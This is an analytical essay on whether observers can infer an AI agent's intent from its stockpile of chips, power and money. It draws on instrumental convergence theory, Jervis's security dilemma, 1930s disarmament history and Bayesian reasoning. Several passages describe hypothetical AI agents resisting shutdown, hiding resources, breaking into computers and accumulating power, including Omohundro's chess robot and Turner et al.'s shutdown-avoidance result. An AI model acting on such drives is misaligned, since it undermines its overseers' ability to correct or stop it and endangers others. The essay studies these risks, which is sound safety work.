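# Whether a stockpile of compute, energy and money can show that an AI agent means to defend or attack

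## What an AI agent would stockpile, and why others would worry

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions with little or no human direction. It needs computer chips to run on, electricity to power them, and money to pay for both. An agent that managed its own affairs might build up a stockpile of chips, chip factories, power supply and money that it could use as it liked. Whether others could tell the agent's intentions from its stockpile is partly a question about advanced AI and partly a much older question about arms races between states.

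Two agents might each build a data center that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. One is a security seeker, which wants only to keep what it has and fears that somebody will switch it off or take its hardware. The other is an expansionist, which would take from its neighbors if it could. Both buy the same chips, cooling equipment and grid capacity. A third agent nearby can count the transformers at both sites and estimate how much computation each owner commands, which gives it some idea of how much harm each could do. It learns far less about which of them would do harm, but it still has to decide whether to build a one-gigawatt data center of its own.

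No known AI agent holds such a stockpile independently of a company or a government. The evidence on whether observers can infer intent from a stockpile therefore comes from states, which have long argued over what each other's forts and fleets mean, and from the companies that build and rent out computing power. States and companies have legislatures, shareholders and employees who talk to outsiders. An AI agent might have none of these, so lessons from arms control may only partly apply.

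### Why agents with different goals would buy the same things

The usual reason for expecting an AI agent to stockpile comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources.

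Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a chess robot that ranks outcomes by a numerical score, its utility function. The score rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. It also has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It would harden its hardware, store its data redundantly, spread copies of itself to different places and install defenses against intruders. Nothing in the score counts against hurting anyone. Omohundro concludes that the robot would break into computers and rob banks if that helped its chess.

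An agent trying to protect itself would need much the same resources as one trying to acquire more. To keep copies of itself in many places, it would need chips and a separate power supply in each. It would also need computation to run its defenses against intrusion. Omohundro (2007) even lists hiding resources among the defensive strategies that self-preservation leads to, so a neighbor who discovered a concealed data center could not infer from the concealment alone that its owner planned an attack.

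The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. These intermediate goals include survival, better technology and resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

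Both men argue from what a rational agent would have reason to do, and neither reports an experiment. Later formal work on power-seeking has reached conflicting results, depending on the assumptions about an agent's goals and options.

### Stockpiling for a modest goal

Bostrom argues that an agent may keep gathering resources even if its goal is bounded, meaning that limited resources can fully meet it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but stopping is never better as long as checking uses up nothing the agent values and the agent has no better use for its resources. Bostrom makes the same argument about an agent that cares only about its home planet. Such an agent would still have a use for resources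 from elsewhere, to work out how best to run the planet and to build ever stronger defenses around it.

The argument depends heavily on what the agent must give up to get more resources. Bostrom's paperclip maker never stops acquiring them because he stipulates that it gives up nothing. If each additional chip requires the agent to give up something it values, it stops once the extra protection is worth less to it than what it would give up. Bostrom accepts a version of this, acknowledging that agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they lack easy ways of getting resources or compete with others of similar power. He adds that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

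That is a large concession, because the question is about an agent with neighbors. Rivals make expansion harder, since they may resist it or strike first, but they also make protection more valuable. Which effect is larger will depend on how threatened the agent thinks it is. An agent with a small goal that feels badly threatened could end up with a bigger stockpile than an agent with a large goal that feels safe. The size of a stockpile would therefore be weak evidence of how ambitious the agent's goal is.

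### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) defined the security dilemma as the situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop other countries' trade and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended. Dependence on outside supplies makes the dilemma worse, because a state that cannot supply its own industry may try to control the places its supplies come from. Jervis offers this as part of the explanation for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. An AI agent that rented its chips and bought its electricity would have a similar motive to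 own the power plant, and then to secure the plant's fuel.

Others would also worry that intentions could change. A contented state may get new leaders, and no government can bind its successors. AI agents might differ from states here, since Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals. But he lists exceptions, and others would still have to find out what the agent's goals were.

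How severe the dilemma is depends partly on the offense–defense balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier for a given outlay. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. As a simplified example, suppose one dollar of defense offsets *d* dollars of attack, and an agent with a stockpile *R* holds out against an attacker with a stockpile *S* with probability *dR* / (*dR* + *S*). If *d* is 1, an agent needs nine times its neighbor's stockpile to have a 90 percent chance of holding out. Two neighbors cannot both have that, so if both want that chance, each keeps building. If *d* is 9, equal stockpiles give both of them a 90 percent chance, and they can stop building.

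Nobody has a reliable value of *d* for contests between AI systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes one clear advantage for defenders on computer networks. They can give their own AI systems as much computing power and information as they like, while an attacker working inside the victim's machines must often use few resources to avoid raising an alarm. The same paper warns against concluding that defense is easier, because the two sides do different tasks, such as creating a password and cracking one. A gigawatt of chips might therefore protect its owner very well or hardly at all, and a neighbor could not tell which by counting electrical transformers.

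The other condition is offense–defense distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell means of attack from means of protection. Jervis gives it more weight than the balance. He writes that a defensive advantage can only soften the security dilemma, while a real difference between offensive and defensive forces comes close to abolishing it. The toy calculation supports this. Suppose *d* is 1 again and each agent has ten units. If all ten can attack, each agent has an even chance of holding out. If nine of the ten can only defend, an attacker brings one unit against ten, and each agent has a 91 percent chance of holding out. The agents also have to be able to see that the units are defensive. If their stockpiles were purely defensive but looked like any others, both agents would be safe without knowing it and would keep building. Some weapons do show the difference. Fixed forts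 are the standard example, because they cannot cross a border.

### What "dual-use" and "fungible" leave unclear

People often call chips and data centers dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The label doesn't distinguish attack from defense. A fort is wholly military but mostly good for defense, while an ordinary civilian railway can carry an invading army. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways to Seistan, a region on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum counted a line as a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and as an offensive advantage if only Russia did. Its author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis.

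An inspector could therefore establish that a data center has a military use without learning whether that use is defensive or offensive. If she finds a military program that looks for weaknesses in software, the owner may want to repair its own systems or break into somebody else's. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that the same raw capability in an AI model can find vulnerabilities for a defender or devise attacks for an aggressor. The evidence from arms control over dual-use technology is mostly about telling civilian from military activity. But an independent AI agent might have no armed forces in the usual sense, and its neighbors would care mainly about whether it could attack them.

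"Fungible" is also a loose term. A resource is fungible if its owner can easily switch it from one use to another, or exchange it for something that can be switched. It can be fungible directly, as when chips used to forecast the weather in the morning are used to test a neighbor's defenses in the afternoon. It can also be fungible indirectly, by freeing another resource. An agent that owns a power plant stops paying for electricity and can spend the money on anything, an effect economists know from studying budgets.

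Forts are hardly fungible in the direct sense, because no one can move them into another country. But they can be fungible in the other sense. A state may build forts along one frontier so that it can attack across another, and Jervis lists this among the reasons why aggressors want defenses. A resource can therefore help an attack somewhere else even if every test of its design suggests that it is defensive.

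### Two claims about what a stockpile can show

The design of a stockpile of compute, energy and money may not reveal its owner's purpose, but its size, location, speed of growth and the computations it runs may still provide limited evidence. This is a weaker claim than saying that no feature of a stockpile could reveal its purpose. If the stronger claim were true, a neighboring agent would have no reason to inspect the stockpile, whereas under the weaker claim inspection has some value, though it may take a lot of resources and leave real doubt.

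Instrumental convergence supports the strong claim less than it first appears to. The thesis concerns the kinds of things agents would want, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not make their particular actions easy to predict. Two agents that both want chips could still buy different quantities, put them in different places or use them differently. If even one such difference reliably followed from the owner's purpose, the strong claim would be false. The weak claim could still be true if there were several, provided that they were faint, slow to appear or easy for an expansionist to fake. Differences in how agents hold money could easily meet that condition, while differences in how they build a chip factory could easily fail it.

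## Weapons whose design shows their purpose

Weapons are a better test than data centers of whether a design can reveal its owner's purpose, because states have long studied each other's arms and negotiated over which ones are for attacking. Jervis argues that a reliable difference between offensive and defensive weapons "comes close to abolishing" the security dilemma, because a state whose weapons cannot be used to attack can build as many as it likes without giving its neighbors a reason to do the same.

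Knowing what weapons are for does not fully protect a state, which could still lose a war. If attacking is much cheaper than defending, conquest remains possible even when everybody can see it coming, and a peaceful state may buy offensive forces because defensive ones are too expensive. A neighbor with defensive arms today may also turn aggressive later.

Where defense is at least as strong as attack, Jervis expects three benefits. Peaceful states can recognize each other by what they buy, so fewer conflicts start because one side wrongly believes the other is expansionist. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor has to build and deploy offensive weapons first. This warning comes only if the aggressor cannot disguise its purchases and needs a fair amount of time to make them, which Jervis thinks is almost always true. A state that can count on warning need not stay heavily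 armed. Finally, states that all want peace can agree to ban offensive weapons.

Such bans have been rare. Jervis cites the Washington naval agreements of 1922 and the US-Soviet treaty against missile defenses. He suggests that bans may be rare because states do not always want to guarantee one another's security, or because they find it hard to say which weapons are offensive.

### Jervis's four worlds

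Jervis combines offense–defense distinguishability with the offense–defense balance to get four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Jervis calls this "doubly dangerous". | The security dilemma remains, but peaceful states may all manage to be secure. |
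| **Observers can tell them apart** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get warning. | Aggressors give themselves away and have little chance of success. Jervis calls this "doubly stable". |

Europe before the First World War resembles the doubly dangerous world. Governments believed that attackers had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, so they raced to arm and, once war seemed likely, to mobilize. Most of history looks more like the world in which defense has the advantage but nobody can tell which states are only defending. Forts and obstacles usually make attacking harder, but the armies and mobile guns that accompany the forts can also support an attack. Observers in that world learn little from the kinds of weapons a state buys and must judge by how much it spends.

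Jervis also says that the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if governments had understood the technology they had. Germany could have secured itself with strong defenses, and France could have made its frontier almost impregnable. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same article, where he writes that for most of the years between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have separated the forces best suited to holding territory from those best suited to taking it. The two statements are compatible if a plainly defensive posture was available and no great power adopted it. Trenches and machine guns would have shown that a state was peaceful only if it had relied on them and its neighbors had recognized them as defensive.

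### Features that tie a weapon to its owner's ground

Jervis holds that the essence of defense is keeping the other side out of one's territory. A purely defensive weapon can do that but cannot enter the enemy's territory, so the sign of such a weapon is a feature that limits where its owner can use it.

Immobility is the clearest sign that a weapon is meant for defense. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference held that weapons that could not move under their own power, or could do so only after a long delay, were good only for defending a state's territory. A state with a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them could not do its neighbors much harm. Warning systems are defensive for the same reason, as are nuclear land mines that close off an invasion route. But immobility shows a defensive purpose only because a fort's guns cannot hit anything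 outside their range. A data center cannot move either, yet software running in it can reach computers on the other side of the world.

Russia's railroads had a defensive feature even though they were not weapons. Russia used a broader gauge than its neighbors, so an invader's trains could not simply cross the border. The difference also complicated any Russian attack. A state that planned to invade by rail would have had a good reason to match its neighbor's track.

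Occasionally a designer can limit a weapon to defense. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships with guns only at the back, so that they could not start a fight. Jervis notes that this doesn't work for more common weapons.

Short range is weaker evidence of a defensive purpose than immobility is. Fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles that cannot reach far into enemy territory are more useful to a defender, but unlike forts they can move forward with an advancing army. Jervis thinks the United States and Israel would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. He finds warships particularly hard to classify, except those with only enough range to guard a coast.

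Some forces can travel but fight well only at home. Guerrillas need help from civilians, who are likely to give it only against a foreign invader. Citizen militias serve short terms, take time to mobilize and may be unwilling to fight for conquest. France made this argument about citizen armies between the world wars, and Germany rejected it.

Other features suggest that a weapon is meant for attack. Heavy tanks and large mobile guns can break through fortifications, which an attacker has to do and a defender usually does not. A defender may still want tanks if its enemy has them. Jervis accepts that France could have halted the German attack of 1940 by using its own tanks properly, but France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none. Germany would have needed them either way, because they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines. One way to classify a weapon is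 therefore to ask whether an attacker or a defender would still want it if the other side had none. Jervis also regards weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive, and sees the same principle behind laws against carrying concealed weapons.

Nuclear weapons reverse some of these readings. When neither side can protect its cities, each deters the other by being able to retaliate. A state that could shield its cities could attack without fearing retaliation, so missile defenses around cities count as offensive. Jervis therefore lists a treaty against missile defenses as a ban on offensive arms. Land-based missiles can either retaliate against cities or strike first at the other side's missiles, so he concludes that an observer can infer very little about intentions from them. Submarine-launched missiles were easier to interpret in the 1970s, because they were probably too inaccurate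 to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon for attacking other submarines. A peaceful state could also give up developing anti-submarine weapons, but it might need them to protect its shipping.

### Sorting weapons at Geneva

Governments tried to write distinctions like these into a treaty at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, with about 55 nations taking part. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, explained the idea to the House of Commons that May (Hansard, 1932). States could agree to cap their numbers of soldiers, ships and aircraft, which he called quantitative disarmament. But each state would have to accept its own cap, and cautious governments would ask for more than they had. Simon wanted to add qualitative disarmament, in which states would give up particular kinds of weapon.

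The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, had already named tanks and heavy mobile guns as peculiarly offensive in *Address Delivered by the Honorable Hugh S. Gibson* (1932), and in April he moved to abolish them along with poison gas. According to the newspaper report *Prohibited Arms*, André Tardieu responded for France by asking whether a country that had broken a treaty by going to war would not also use the weapons that a treaty prohibited.

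The conference nevertheless approved the principle in April. It told its commissions of experts to look for weapons that were especially offensive in character, especially effective against national defense, or especially threatening to civilians (Hansard 1932, 8 June). A weapon could meet one of these tests without meeting the others. A bomber may terrify a city but be unable to hold territory, and a gun that can smash a fort may be of little use against a city far behind it.

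The experts on land weapons could not agree about tanks. At a meeting on 31 May, according to a telegram that Gibson sent to Washington, Britain proposed to treat all armored fighting vehicles over 25 tons as specifically offensive. France replied that only tanks of about 70 tons could be used against permanent fortifications, so only those should count. This puzzled Gibson, who had understood the French to believe that medium tanks could be offensive and that very heavy ones were purely defensive, because they could not travel far. Both French arguments have some merit, since a very heavy tank can break a fort, which suggests attack, but has a short range, which suggests defense. Even if the experts had agreed on the tank's weight, armor and range, they would still have had to decide which feature mattered more.

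They also had reasons not to agree. An American colonel on the technical committee blamed political concerns for its failure to define a tank. The defeated powers wanted everyone to lose the weapons that the peace treaties had taken from them. France would not accept any restriction on mechanized warfare, and Britain feared restrictions on its lighter vehicles. The deadlock is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the weapons were hard to classify.

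In June the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) reported that the committee had admitted it could not agree unanimously that any single land weapon was offensive. The air commission had reached an unhelpful decision in May. It found that all air armaments had some offensive use, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported, but that this did not rule out defensive uses. Delegates also disagreed about ships. Time quoted a French delegate who called the German "pocket battleship", a small ship with heavy guns, definitely offensive. A German delegate responded by asking about the big ships that had blockaded his country's ports in the First World War.

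Jervis finds that most nations did agree that heavy tanks and large mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker, one of the few points on which they agreed. The land committee's admission does not contradict this, because the committee needed unanimity. In July the conference adopted a resolution calling for a limit on the weight of tanks and allowing separate size limits for coastal, fortress and mobile guns. The separate limits depended on finding an effective way to stop owners from quickly making fixed guns mobile. A fixed gun is good evidence of a defensive purpose only if its owner would need a long time to make it mobile. The negotiations ended without a general treaty.

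### Madariaga's objection

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the negotiations, did not think anyone could draw the distinction. Whether a weapon is offensive or defensive, he said, depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister agreed, saying that one could discover what arms were for only by inquiring into the intentions of the country that held them. If he was right, arms are useless as evidence of intentions, because an observer would have to know the intentions first to tell what the arms were for.

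Simon replied that even without a fine line between offensive and defensive weapons, some were "well on this or that side of the line". He gave the Commons the example of heavily armored forts a suitable distance behind a border to hold up an invader. The distance matters because forts right on a frontier can shelter an army that is about to cross it. Germany complained in 1932 that France's forts were offensive for that reason.

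His other argument, based on the Treaty of Versailles, is less convincing. He asked why, if the distinction was meaningless, the victors of the First World War had chosen those particular weapons to prohibit to Germany. The list shows what the victors feared, and they may have wanted to deny Germany some weapons that would have helped it to resist them. Other governments did not accept the argument consistently. In the air commission that same month, the Wanganui Chronicle reported, the German delegate pointed out that Versailles had abolished his country's military aviation because it was aggressive. Germany wanted the commission to class all military aviation as offensive, but lost by 22 votes to seven.

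Madariaga's remark is not true of every weapon, because a line of forts well behind a border cannot occupy the country on the other side. But most of the weapons the delegates were arguing about were more like tanks than forts, and Simon could claim only that some of these were more suitable for a ban than others.

### Peaceful states with tanks and aggressors with forts

Even observers who agree on what a weapon is good for may misjudge why a state bought it. Jervis gives several reasons for a peaceful state to want offensive arms. Defensive arms may be too expensive. The state may need to recover land that it loses at the start of a war, though it could perhaps wait to buy the weapons until war seemed likely. It may also believe that its enemy will make peace only after losing territory, or it may have promised to attack if the enemy invades an ally. After the First World War, France had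 commitments of this kind to allies in Eastern Europe, whom it could protect only by attacking Germany. If it could do so, it was a potential danger to Germany whatever it intended.

Aggressors also build forts. Hitler had a line of them, as France did. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once the fortifications in the west were ready, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. He expected the forts to keep the French army out, as their design suggested, which would leave countries that were relying on that army to enter Germany with less protection.

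Anti-aircraft weapons can make an attack possible, even though they look as defensive as forts because they have to wait for enemy aircraft to come to them. Jervis writes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without effective air defenses covering the battlefield. Those defenses did protect against aircraft, but to see the danger, an observer would have had to consider them together with the army they protected.

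Defensive weapons are therefore reassuring mainly when a state has little else. Jervis accepts that an aggressor could want them for protection, but adds that a state relying mostly on them could not menace others. A fort alone does little to rule out an attack, but a state with forts, fixed guns and no mobile army cannot invade until it builds one.

### Warships and merchant ships

Visible design was more useful in the naval treaties between the wars. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy reached agreement at Washington in 1922, but only the first three fully agreed at London in 1930. The treaties limited physical features as well as numbers. A draft convention in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), which took most of its naval figures from these treaties, set a maximum of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for a battleship, and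 27,000 tons and 8-inch guns for an aircraft carrier.

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why states could accept limits on ships without sending inspectors everywhere. A warship's size, shape and construction material set it apart from a civilian vessel, so governments could check a naval agreement using their own intelligence or monitoring with limited access. They had good reason to avoid more intrusive inspections, since foreigners who entered a shipyard to count battleships could also learn about the other vessels there. A ship's exact tonnage would have been harder to check from a distance, but governments did not have to worry that a rival's cargo ships were battleships in disguise.

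This is evidence that observers could tell military from civilian use, but not that they could tell a fleet built for attack from one built for defense. The Washington agreements did try to favor defense, and a Japanese diplomat later described his country's principle as having "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". But the agreements did this mainly through numbers and geography. Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of America's, too small to defeat the American fleet except near Japan's home islands. The United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific, which made attacking Japan harder because the American fleet would have no protected bases nearby. Until 1930 Japan could also build unlimited cruisers, destroyers and submarines to weaken an American fleet crossing the ocean.

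Forts are usually considered defensive, but in the agreement on islands the parties treated the defenses of an American base near Japan as a threat, because a fortified base there would have helped the American navy to attack. The United States refused to consider limits on its defenses in Hawaii, a few thousand miles farther east, on the grounds that they posed no threat to Japan. Whether the same fortifications were defensive or potentially offensive therefore depended on their location.

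A ship's hull can show almost conclusively that the ship is a warship, but not whether its owner means to attack. For most weapons, Jervis asks only whether the weapon is "more useful in attack or in defense". By that standard, a heavy mobile gun is evidence of a plan to attack and a fixed gun is evidence against one, but either inference could be wrong about a particular owner.

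## How an observer reasons from a stockpile to its purpose

To see how far a fixed gun or a heavy mobile one should change an observer's mind about its owner, it helps to put numbers on the inference, even invented ones. The observer needs three. One is how likely she thought it was, before she saw the stockpile, that the owner was an expansionist. The others are how likely an expansionist would be to build such a stockpile and how likely a security seeker would be to build the same one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines them:

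*posterior odds = prior odds × P(stockpile | expansionist) ÷ P(stockpile | security seeker)*

The odds are the probability that the owner is an expansionist divided by the probability that it is a security seeker. The prior odds are the odds before the observer sees the stockpile, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(stockpile | expansionist) is the probability that an expansionist would have this stockpile. Dividing it by the same probability for a security seeker gives the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, both kinds of owner were equally likely to have this stockpile, so the observer learns nothing from it about which kind she faces.

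### Three stockpiles

Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the owner is an expansionist (odds of 0.25). The probabilities below are invented, because nobody has data on what independent AI agents would build.

| What the observer finds | Probability if the owner is an expansionist | Probability if the owner is a security seeker | Likelihood ratio | Revised chance that the owner is an expansionist |
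|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Fixed defenses and nothing else | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Four times what defense seems to need | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |

Nearly all expansionists and nearly all security seekers would want general-purpose chips, so finding them barely changes the observer's estimate of how likely the owner is to be an expansionist. She would need about twelve independent findings of the same strength to reach even odds, and such findings would rarely be independent. For example, a one-gigawatt data center needs chips, transformers and cooling equipment together, so once she has counted the chips, she learns almost nothing more about the owner's purpose by counting the transformers.

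Finding only fixed defenses greatly lowers the observer's estimate that the owner is an expansionist, mostly because the owner has no other forces. Expansionists build forts too. If 60 percent of expansionists and 90 percent of security seekers had forts of some kind, seeing a fort would lower the estimate only to 14 percent. To reach 3 percent, the observer has to be confident that she has seen everything the owner has. If expansionists could hide their other forces well enough that 30 percent of them, rather than 10 percent, appeared to have only fixed defenses, her estimate would be 10 percent.

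The oversized stockpile is strong evidence, even though only half of all expansionists would have one, because a security seeker so rarely would. Governments reason the same way when they look for an innocent explanation and fail to find one. Jervis notes that a rival's roads and railways cause more alarm if they have no commercial value, because then the rival can want them only for military reasons. In 1906 Britain rejected a Russian protest about British activities in a district of Persia, arguing that the district mattered to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack the Indian frontier or to pressure Britain by appearing ready to.

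Observers can be too quick to rule out the innocent explanation. When the US Senate considered the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation contemplating aggression had any reason to fear it. He added that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. In terms of Bayes' rule, Acheson assumed that the probability of a peaceful state objecting was about zero, which makes any objection close to proof of guilt. Jervis uses the exchange to show what happens when statesmen do not see that their own arms and alliances can frighten a peaceful country.

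Two observers who agree about every likelihood can still reach different conclusions if they start from different priors. After seeing the oversized stockpile, an observer who began at 2 percent ends at 17 percent, while one who began at 50 percent ends at 91 percent. Between the world wars, France consistently saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, although both were looking at the same German army.

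What the observer should do also depends on how much she could lose. Suppose a precaution uses one unit of her resources and would save her *L* units if the owner turned out to be an expansionist. The precaution is worth taking if the chance that the owner is an expansionist is greater than 1/*L*. A neighbor that would lose four units without the precaution should act if that chance is above 25 percent. It would do nothing after finding general-purpose chips, but would act after finding the oversized stockpile. A more vulnerable neighbor that would lose 20 units should act above 5 percent, so it would already be taking precautions before it saw anything, and would stop only if it found the fixed defenses. Finding the chips would not change what either neighbor did. Jervis describes a similar difference between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea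 and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, but Austria would have been in serious danger by then.

### When an owner has more than it needs for defense

An observer may learn something from the size of a stockpile even when the type of resource reveals nothing. Size is most informative where defending is easier than attacking. In the simplified contest from earlier, in which one dollar of defense offsets *d* dollars of attack, an agent that matches its neighbor's stockpile holds out 90 percent of the time if *d* is 9. Quadrupling its stockpile raises that only to 97 percent, so an agent seeking security would gain little by doing so. An expansionist would need nine times its neighbor's stockpile just to have an even chance of conquering it, which gives it a strong reason to keep buying.

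If *d* is 1, a frightened agent and an expansionist are much harder to tell apart. Quadrupling the stockpile raises the chance of holding out from 50 to 80 percent, which a frightened agent might think well worthwhile. An expansionist can get a 50 percent chance of conquest with a stockpile no larger than its neighbor's. This fits Jervis's view that the level of arms spending gives important evidence of intentions when defense has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike. The 0.05 in the table therefore depends on the unknown value of *d*.

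Japan made an argument from quantity at the London naval conference of 1930. The United States wanted Japan to have 60 percent as many heavy cruisers as America, and Japan wanted 70 percent. The cruisers would be the same under either ratio, so their design could not show whether a fleet was meant for attack or defense. The Japanese spokesman said that the extra ten percent would enable America to attack, and that by insisting on it the Americans would seem to be trying to keep that possibility open. American naval officers accepted part of this argument, agreeing that a ratio of ten to six would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

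The Japanese therefore had stronger evidence about what the American fleet could do than about what the United States wanted. The United States held the Philippines, and Jervis explains that it could not defend them without denying Japan the ability to protect its home islands. Even if the United States had wanted only to keep what it had, it would have had a reason to insist on 60 percent. The probability that a security seeker would do so was not small, so the likelihood ratio was modest.

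Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, reasoned in the same way about Germany in January 1939. Mussolini had told him that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, so Germany could not want more arms for defense, and asked "what then did she want them for?" He was right to be suspicious, since Germany invaded Poland that September. But he also knew that Germany had taken Austria and part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, so it is hard to say how much the size of its forces alone would have shown about its intentions.

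Jervis warns that inferring a stockpile's purpose from its size is especially likely to go wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others. An observer who thinks she is harmless will underestimate what her neighbor needs for defense, and will judge a stockpile excessive even when the neighbor considers it the bare minimum. If she responds by building up her own stockpile, she gives the neighbor more reason to have a large one.

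The neighbor's needs also depend on how many enemies it expects to face at once. If four of five agents have ten units each, the fifth needs ten to match them one at a time, but forty if it fears they will all attack together. If it builds up forty, an observer who assumes its enemies would attack one at a time will see four times what defense requires, even though the agent may only want to survive. Winston Churchill, as head of the British navy, had a similar worry about small countries that were buying big warships, because a hostile power might acquire those ships through purchase, diplomacy or threats. It is nearly impossible for every state to be able to hold off several neighbors at once, so if all of them try, they will all appear to have too much.

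Suppose that defensive need grows with rivals' holdings in this way, so that 40 percent of security seekers, rather than 5 percent, would hold what looks like four times too much. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to 1.25, and the observer's estimate falls from 71 percent to 24, barely above the 20 percent she started with, even though the stockpile is the same. An argument from quantity therefore depends on how well the observer can estimate what the owner fears, and she may know less about that than about how many chips it has.

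Owners also differ in how much safety they want. Jervis says a state may acquire extremely large numbers of nuclear missiles because it wants insurance or because it plans to attack. He suggests that the difference might show over time, because a merely insecure state will reduce its arms if others conciliate it. Testing this can be dangerous. After the First World War, Britain was inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances, and it pursued a policy that would have suited such a Germany.

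### How far convergence weakens the evidence

The poor result for general-purpose chips follows from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. The more goals a resource serves, the less an observer learns about an agent's goal from finding it. If at least 90 percent of security seekers and at least 90 percent of expansionists would acquire a resource, the likelihood ratio must lie between 0.9 and 1.11, so an initial estimate of 20 percent cannot fall below 18 percent or rise above 22. If convergence is weaker and the minimum is only 50 percent for each group, the ratio can range from 0.5 to 2, and the new estimate from 11 to 33 percent.

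*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove something like convergence. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is roughly the average reward an optimal agent could collect starting from it, taken over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay put or move to one other place and remain there has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the higher of two random rewards.

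One way to find which action is optimal for most reward functions is to take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each action optimal. The action that leaves more options open tends to be optimal more often, as a simple case shows. An agent at a fork can go left to a single final state, or right to a place where it can choose between two. If the three final states get rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them, and in four the highest reward is on the right. With a hundred final states on the right and one on the left, going right would be best in 100 cases out of 101.

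Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown if it is a state they can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying away from the ghosts, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's scoring system.

An observer learns little about an agent's goal from an action that suits most goals. If she sees an agent go right at the fork with two options, she can rule out the third of reward assignments that favored going left. At the fork with a hundred options, she can rule out only about one percent.

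This theorem does not directly apply to stockpiles of chips, however. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds, and its proof requires particular symmetries in their structure. Real agents rarely act optimally or see everything that matters. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize, but only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, would disempower others.

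"Most reward functions" also gives every shuffle equal weight, though the paper acknowledges that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good goals. An observer also needs to know what security seekers and expansionists do. Either group's goals could be a small share of all possible goals, so a statement about the majority might be true of neither group.

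In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that convergence is much weaker than people suppose. He distinguishes between resources being useful to an agent and it being rational for the agent to pursue them. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI system that wanted only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by gathering resources first.

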